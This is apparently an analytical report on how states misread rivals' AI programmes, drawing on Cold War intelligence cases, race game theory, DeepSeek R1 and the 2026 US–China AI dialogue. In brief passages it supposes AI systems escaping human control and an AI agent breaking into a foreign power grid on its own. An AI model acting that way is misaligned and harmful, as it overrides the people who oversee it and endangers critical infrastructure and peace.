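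### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 and ran it from 1982 to 1992. The trade ministry, which many Americans credited with Japan's economic miracle, aimed to build a new kind of computer that could draw logical conclusions and work out what its user wanted. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. The cost averaged about $42 million a year.

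Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher whose work had partly inspired the project, raised the loudest alarm. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how he praised the project in a keynote in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck claimed that Japan was trying to become the world's dominant industrial power and called for a large national project in response.

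Garvey argues that Feigenbaum was trying to rescue his field, which had lost much of its military funding in the 1970s after researchers broke too many promises. The Japanese planned a basic research project with no commercial products. But the fear had some basis, because Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade. Feigenbaum may well have believed his warning and also seen that it would bring in money.

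Officials made the same argument inside the Pentagon. In September 1982 Robert Kahn of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, proposed a large programme in AI and computing. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, reports that Kahn justified the programme's size by competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as America on one kind of AI technology. Michael Dertouzos of MIT said that when he learned of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming" to company presidents. Other academics were less worried but supported Kahn because they expected some of the funding.

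| Programme | Who ran it | Period | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan's government | 1982–92 | $417 million |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA | 1983–93 | $1 billion |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation | American companies | From 1983, over eight years | $300 million |
| Alvey | British government and industry | Five years from 1983 | £350 million, or about $500 million |
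| ESPRIT | European Commission | Five years | $1.5 billion |

Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) gives the Alvey programme's funding as £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry. Together, the four Western programmes cost about $3.3 billion, eight times as much as the Japanese project. DARPA planned to spend $150 million a year on Strategic Computing by the programme's third year, more than three times the Japanese project's average annual spending.

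But Japan was only one reason for this spending. In the summary of its public plan, *Strategic Computing* (October 1983), DARPA argued from battlefield needs, such as self-driving vehicles, and did not mention Japan. Roland also credits the Reagan administration's military build-up and researchers' belief that the technology was ready. Citing Japan seems to have worked best on Congress, but DARPA would probably have asked for some of the money anyway. Europe's motives are also disputed. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, says Europeans set up ESPRIT in response to Japan, while Garvey says they were responding to the size of the American programme. If Garvey is right, an exaggerated threat from Japan led America to spend, and that spending then alarmed Europe.

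The mistake was corrected mainly because the technology disappointed everyone, and intelligence agencies played little part. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that Japan's Fifth Generation project had missed many of its goals and that the government was offering the software to anyone who wanted it, including foreigners (the story is reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel was more positive in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), praising the project's use of logic to design hardware and software together and its gains from running many calculations at once.

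DARPA also failed to build the machines its planners had wanted, which would see, hear, speak and think like a human. That goal is close to what people now call AGI. DARPA dropped the parts that weren't working and kept the rest under the name "high performance computing". One participant at a conference on Strategic Computing had already declared it a success because "we've got the money." Garvey observes that Americans called the Japanese project a failure without judging their own by the same standard.

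Treleaven credits the mistake with bringing together European companies and universities that had hardly spoken to one another for years. In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), Garvey calls the episode a global arms race that lasted more than a decade. It doesn't meet the stricter definition of a state race, since Strategic Computing cost only about $100 million a year, a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget. In the 1980s, governments could copy one another's programmes without much danger because nobody knew how to make the machines work.

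### Two programmes that other governments missed

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. Houghton reports that intelligence officers, scientists and political leaders generally agreed that the earliest probable date was 1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. An American plane picked up radioactive debris a few days later, but the news spread slowly, and on 20 September the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

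The analysts had based their timetable largely on how long the work had taken America and on how little uranium they thought the Soviets had. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, had given them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and copying a working design can be much faster than inventing one. Soviet authorities were also mining uranium in occupied East Germany.

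President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, only five months after the test. But after the Alsos mission's discovery and the September 1961 estimate, American leaders mostly kept building. That difference isn't surprising, because officials can respond to bad news by starting new work, while responding to good news may mean cutting programmes that already have staff, factories and supporters in Congress.

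The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons, and then expanded its programme. Its leaders created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business while developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

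One clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and the argument lasted for more than a decade. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

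Anyone who took the lack of proof of a Soviet biological weapons program in 1985 as evidence of restraint would have been badly wrong. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a factory that grows microbes for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, so outsiders would have seen about the same thing whether or not the Soviets had a weapons program.

Soviet officials misjudged America in turn. Many assumed that President Nixon was lying when he said he had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's second-in-command, said he believed in a secret American programme until he toured the supposed sites in December 1991 and found nothing. For two decades, he and his colleagues had treated the lack of evidence as proof that the Americans were hiding the programme well, and had built weapons to match it.

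### What carries over to AI

AI development, like missile deployment, leaves some physical traces that satellites can photograph, including data centres, cooling equipment and power lines. Analysts could use these pictures to judge whether China had enough computing power for a very large training run, much as the CIA asked where half a million construction workers might be.

But a data centre, unlike a launch complex, has many possible uses, and in this respect AI is closer to biological weapons. A photograph of the roof can't show whether the chips inside are training a frontier model, running a shopping website or standing idle. It also can't show whether a government chose the work.

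Counting sites is also less useful for judging an AGI programme than it was for judging a missile programme. A country needed hundreds of ICBMs to threaten America's nuclear forces, so searchers were bound to find a few of them. An AGI programme might need only one large site, and the same calculation that ruled out 25 hidden missile complexes gave an even chance of missing a single one. Espionage like Fuchs's is also possible, since a thief could copy a finished model onto a few hard drives. A country might therefore get a model without building the data centre that trained it.

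AI capabilities are even harder to observe than computing power. The Soviets had to fly their missiles to find out whether they worked, and American radar in Turkey could track the flights. A developer can test a model in the building where it was trained, and outsiders may learn what it can do only when someone releases or uses it.

Documents and insiders would therefore matter more than photographs. Goudsmit had the Strasbourg papers, Penkovsky supplied thousands of pages on the Soviet armed forces, and Pasechnik knew what his own institute was making. This kind of evidence should be easier to get about AI than it was about Soviet rocketry, because AI researchers change employers, publish papers and talk to colleagues abroad. But an insider can still be wrong about the other side, as Alibek was.

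AI may differ most from these earlier cases in how fast it develops. Americans needed about four years to disprove the missile gap and seventeen to learn the truth about Soviet biological weapons, while AI developers release new generations of models within months of one another. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. If Americans took as long to correct a mistake about China as they did to correct the missile gap, their leaders would have to make most of their important decisions during that ambiguous period, without knowing whether they had a rival.

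## How misread signals could start a race

A government that wrongly suspects a rival of racing may prepare for a race and so lead the rival to start one. This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. States have no higher authority to protect them, so each arms for its own safety. Its neighbours can't be sure that it will only defend itself, so they arm too. Everyone can end up less safe even if nobody wanted to attack.

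In his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", Robert Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, because a state that expects whoever strikes first to win has a strong reason to attack before its rival does. The second is whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, so a state that builds one shows that it is mainly worried about its own safety, whereas a tank division can be used for either defence or attack.

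| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell the preparations apart | Most dangerous: states arm early and assume the worst | States worry, but can protect themselves without threatening others much |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors still have an opening | Safest |

### Where AI fits

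Anyone who expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage already believes that attack will have the advantage over defence. Rendall and colleagues collect the arguments for and against this view. Some analysts fear that AI could help states invent biological weapons, find an enemy's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that states could thwart such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner gains much from it. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even a groundless fear of a first strike can make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

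AI does badly on Jervis's other condition. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly indistinguishable, so a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. They think a project to build superintelligence would be much easier to recognise, since it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. That argument is weaker now that companies build the largest data centres, train frontier models in them and sell them to banks and armies. From outside, a state's superintelligence project could look just like a company training its next model.

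Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could therefore each conclude they were ahead and enter a war that both expected to win.

### A two-state game

A simple game shows when a suspicion should change what a state does. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

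| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival is racing. Holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, which simplifies to 3 − p. Racing is therefore better when p is above one third. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and will each settle for a rabbit if they distrust one another. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

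If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5 − 3p. For any p, that is more than the 4 − 4p from holding back, so the state should race even if it is certain its rival won't. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players race and do worse than if both had held back, but neither can do better by holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table with the same structure to represent the case for racing before they argue against it. Of the two games, only the stag hunt is one where evidence about the rival's intentions can change a state's decision.

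In the stag hunt, small misreadings can be enough to start a race. With the illustrative inputs used earlier, an observer started with a 20% estimate that China was racing, and a pledge to lead the world in AI raised it to 24%. Translating one clause of China's five-year plan as "AGI" raised it to 33%, the threshold at which the state should be indifferent between racing and holding back. Mistakenly counting ten repeated pledges as independent evidence raised it to 76%, which would lead the state to race.

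A state must also consider what its rival believes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival is determined to race, and that otherwise it will race only if it mistakenly believes the state is racing. If a peaceful rival makes this mistake with probability q, the chance that the rival races is 0.2 + 0.8q, which exceeds the one-third threshold for racing when q is above one sixth. A state could therefore reasonably start racing because it saw more than a one-in-six chance that a peaceful rival had misread it.

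### Which game do the modellers think states face?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. One of them is certain to reach AGI, and the first to do so gets A while the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of arriving first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war. Despite its title, the paper does not say that states are bound to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

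Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the cost, c. If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which works like the stag hunt.

Suppose that arriving first is worth 100, arriving second is worth 20, and x is 20%. Two cautious countries can each expect 60, while one that accelerates alone can expect 84 minus the cost. At a cost of 10, it gets 74, so it should accelerate whatever its rival does. At a cost of 30, it gets 54, so it would rather hold back if its rival does too. With these payoffs, a country in the coordination game should accelerate if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is above 1 − 24 ÷ c, where c is the cost.

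Katzke and Futerman say more firmly that states face a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that a weapon that powerful would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and give whoever ran it enormous power at home. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody built it. They assign a state a payoff of 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, a state should race only if it is at least about 89% sure that its rival will.

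| Model | Key assumption | Race if the chance that the rival is racing is above |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state game | Racing alone pays 3 | 33% |
| Two-state game | Racing alone pays 5 | Always race |
| Abraham and colleagues, illustrative values | Shared cost of 10 | Always race |
| Abraham and colleagues, illustrative values | Shared cost of 30 | 20% |
| Abraham and colleagues, illustrative values | Shared cost of 60 | 60% |
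| Katzke and Futerman | Their published payoffs | 89% |

The thresholds vary this much because each modeller chose the payoffs, so the models can't show which game Washington and Beijing are in. That depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think AGI is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a rule for when a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of losing control is enough. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more, but they don't decide American policy.

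Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited by its assumption that both countries have the same information and see the risks the same way. This limitation is serious here. If American leaders thought the dangers were small, they would race whatever they believed about China. Chinese leaders who feared the dangers would want to hold back, but only if they thought America was holding back too. Evidence about the other country's intentions would then matter a great deal in Beijing but hardly at all in Washington.

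Abraham and colleagues also examine a version in which AGI might arrive in any round. They find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, as long as cautious progress brings greater benefits in the meantime. Leaders who expect AGI within a few years have less reason to be patient. Other models also leave some room for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks which build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

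### When knowing more makes things worse

Better information, meant to prevent misreading, can also raise the risk, as Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in their 2016 paper *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The danger grows with the number of teams, their hostility to one another, and how much they know about one another's capabilities and their own. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it must give up to win, so it has more reason to take that risk than a team that knows nothing.

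This does not contradict the two-state game, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams are already racing and learn how capable their rivals are. In the two-state game, a state learns whether its rival is racing at all, and learning that it is not can prevent a race. Ideally, governments would prove that they had no crash programme without showing how good their models were. In practice, outsiders usually learn how good the models are but not whether there is a crash programme, because companies publish test results while governments keep their plans private.

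### How each side could misread the other

The cases examined earlier contain the materials for similar mistakes in both capitals.

| Signal | How Americans could misread China | How Chinese officials could misread America |
|---|---|---|
| Company plans | Taking DeepSeek's goal of AGI for the government's | Taking Stargate's private $500 billion target for public money |
| Speeches for a home audience | Hearing a pledge to lead in AI by 2030 as a deadline for AGI | Hearing "whoever wins AI wins" as a war plan, when Trump was arguing against regulation |
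| Translation | Reading every use of 通用人工智能 as "AGI" | Reading "super intelligence" in an American budget as a system smarter than any human |
| Dual-use purchases | Seeing subsidised data centres as one giant training site | Seeing the Solstice science supercomputer as the start of a state AGI project |
| Secrecy | Treating missing PLA documents as proof of a hidden programme | Treating AI agreements for classified networks as proof of one |

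These would be reasonable mistakes. Chinese companies do answer to the Communist Party, and Trump did announce Stargate at the White House. An analyst who always dismissed such signals would miss a real race. But most of the errors in the table lead people to see a race where none exists, and an official who makes several of them may think that several independent sources agree.

Misreadings caused by secrecy are the hardest to correct. A government can explain a mistranslated phrase or publish a contract, but it can't easily prove that it has no secret laboratory. Anyone who assumes, as Michael Kuiken does, that China's best work is always "behind the curtain" would reject any such proof, and so would a Chinese official who assumed the same about the Pentagon.

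### Washington and DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether developers would still need so many chips. The investor Marc Andreessen said R1 was AI's "Sputnik moment". President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also said cheaper AI could be a good thing. Within days Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off American cooperation with China on AI.

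Much of the confusion arose because many commentators treated about $5.6 million as the full cost of matching the best American models. DeepSeek's engineers had given that figure for only the final training run of the model R1 was built on, and had explained that it left out earlier research and experiments. The misreading made Chinese developers look far more efficient than they were.

R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company was close behind the leading American developers, but poor evidence of what the Chinese government wanted, because a hedge fund had paid for the work. Comparing it to Sputnik obscured this difference, since the Soviet state had built and launched the satellite. Americans had learned more about Chinese capabilities than about Chinese intentions, and that kind of news raises the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

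The alarm may also have changed how Beijing treated its developers. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. If the report was right, American officials lost some of their best chances to find out what those people were working on. An American who already suspected a hidden programme would have seen the advice as another sign of one, even if Beijing only wanted to protect trade secrets.

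OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate the day after DeepSeek released R1. An observer in Beijing could easily have mistaken Stargate for an American response to R1, although planning for a $500 billion project must have started earlier.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, declared a race for global dominance and included a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, complained about chip supply and limits on talent exchange, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. His government released a 13-point plan for global AI governance the same day.

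Li didn't name the United States, but it was natural to hear his speech as a reply to Trump. The timing is weak evidence that it was one, because the conference takes place every year and diplomats would have needed more than three days to prepare the new organisation he proposed. China could sincerely want cooperation and also want to lead the body that organised it, so an American who saw the proposal as a bid for influence would have been partly right.

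Neither purpose required a race to AGI. If Chinese leaders had taken the American plan as the start of one, they would have had reason to respond with a crash programme of their own. The AI+ opinions came out a month later, but officials had probably written most of them before July, so the five-year plan of March 2026 is a better test of whether they did. It contains no sign of a crash programme, though Chinese leaders could have started one in secret.

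Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea that a race is under way takes hold. They write that if Washington goaded Beijing into a race, America could lose, the competition could lead to war, or humans could lose control of the AI they had built. Beijing offered diplomacy in Shanghai three days after Washington declared a race. But that doesn't guarantee it will stay calm, particularly now that the minister of state security has named American models as threats to China's infrastructure.

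### What experiments show about reading signals

There is little direct evidence on how officials interpret a rival's AI programme. In one of the closest studies, an experiment published in 2018, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon asked about 90 current and former members of Israel's parliament to judge a foreign leader's resolve after public threats or costly military preparations. Both signals made the leader seem more resolved, but how credible the politicians found them depended on their general views of foreign policy. Military or political experience made little difference. An AI treaty might therefore reassure one cabinet minister and leave another suspicious. But the experiment was about threats, and promises of restraint may be harder to believe.

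Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, published in 2024. They found that the public in both countries showed the kind of thinking that drives a security dilemma. Asking people to consider the other side's point of view helped less than scholars had hoped and could backfire. Officials know more than the public, but they may be no better at considering the other side's point of view.

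War games provide evidence more specific to AI. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, run over four years, in which players take the roles of governments and companies developing AI. The organisers concluded that races were destabilising and that avoiding disaster depended heavily on international cooperation. The report is a useful record of how such a contest can unfold, but it relies on the observations of organisers who also wrote the rules. A better test would give real officials the same evidence about a rival, vary whether a company or a ministry was responsible for it, and measure how much their estimates of a race changed.

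### If the rival really is racing

Restraint is a disaster if the rival races and wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that even a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind, and that any treaty would be unstable because a signatory could too easily break out of it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes Hunter Ash, who contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which a country can own without using and retaliate with if attacked. Ash thinks building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that holds back from building it has nothing to retaliate with.

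Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example that shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America stops, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would accept the 10% risk and go ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think a state can influence its opponent's choice.

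The essay correctly replies to Ash that the fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state can't lose to a rival that holds back. But the fear does lower how likely the rival must be to race before a state should race too. For example, the chance of losing control might be 20%, and the resulting catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is only as bad as victory is good, a state should race once it sees at least a 56% chance that its rival is racing. If defeat is as bad as the catastrophe, that threshold falls to 20%.

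Defeat would be worse if the leader got there by a sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI's military value grew gradually, other states could develop their own and keep up. A state that had held back could then respond late and lose little. In the two-state game, raising the payoff for restraint against a racer from 0 to 1 moves the threshold from 33% to 50%. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest policies that could have this effect. They want America to make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win a race or slow one down. These precautions would be useful whether or not China was racing, though Beijing might misread the military ones.

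Racing is dangerous even for a state with a good reason to race. A rival that believed it was about to lose permanently might strike first at data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or America would go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless, but they think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Aschenbrenner hopes that America could use a comfortable lead to spend more time on safety. Rendall and colleagues respond that he assumes China would let America reach superintelligence first, and that an American government with such a lead would choose to slow down.

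In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make the world more stable. Faster development could shorten the period when nobody knows who is ahead. But this helps only if leaders stay calm during that period, and moving faster also gives them less time to discover that they have misread each other.

### Reassurance that costs something

A promise not to race is weak reassurance, because a racing state could make it as easily as a peaceful one. A more convincing signal is an action that would set a racing state back much more than a peaceful one. For example, a state that let inspectors into its largest data centres would lose only some privacy if it had nothing to hide, but would have to give up its programme if it were racing. The chip sales and refusals of 2026 have already provided some reassurance by accident, since each government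 gave up something that a racing state would have wanted to keep.

Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control, as America shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They say this would signal a wish to avoid a race. They also say no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. That is a good reason to share the research, but it weakens the signal, because a racing state would have the same interest and might share its methods too.

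Verification requires inspectors to see enough to know that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They propose keeping the chips that train the largest models in different buildings from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other. They also propose using satellite pictures, outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into the chips.

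These methods don't have to be perfect. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is racing, and that inspectors would find a real programme half the time. If they find nothing, the state's estimate falls to 33%, the threshold in the two-state game. If inspectors would find a real programme three-quarters of the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate to 20%, and the state can safely hold back.

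Verification could become harder. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that developers might learn to spread a training run over many small sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware. Verification is therefore most useful while frontier training still needs enormous data centres.

### The Trump–Xi talks

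The two governments took a first step when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Their accounts agree on the practical points but use different names for the subject.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New forum | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November | A "China-U.S. AI dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next round in November |
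| What to call AI | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of this among the eight listed outcomes |
| AI incidents | A communication channel | A communication channel |
| Military crises | Faster work on communication | A memorandum to be signed as soon as possible |

The American version comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese version comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The difference over the name could cause real trouble. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, but Chinese officials who gave the term its ordinary meaning might think that Americans wanted to discuss machines smarter than humans.

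The incident channel is the most useful result. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid on its own, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But a racing state would also want such a channel, to avoid an accidental war. The agreement makes a crisis less dangerous, but it is weak evidence of whether either side is racing. CBS News reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up.

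Foreign minister Wang Yi came closer to addressing a race. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". The phrase sounds much like a promise not to seek a decisive strategic advantage. But Wang was describing the relationship as a whole, and he gave up nothing by saying it.

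The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed a definition. Trump may have meant any AI, while Xi may have been thinking of something that could escape human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents them as further apart, with Trump opposing global rules and Xi favouring cooperation on safety.

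Washington had issued the chip rule three days before the meeting. Because the rule was expensive for American exporters and the guardrails cost nothing, a Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would have been right to give the rule more weight.

The dialogue could produce better evidence if each government told the other in advance about the largest training runs in its country, including who was paying and what the model was for. A government with a secret programme would then have to leave it out or lie about it, and satellite pictures, chip records or a defector might expose the deception.
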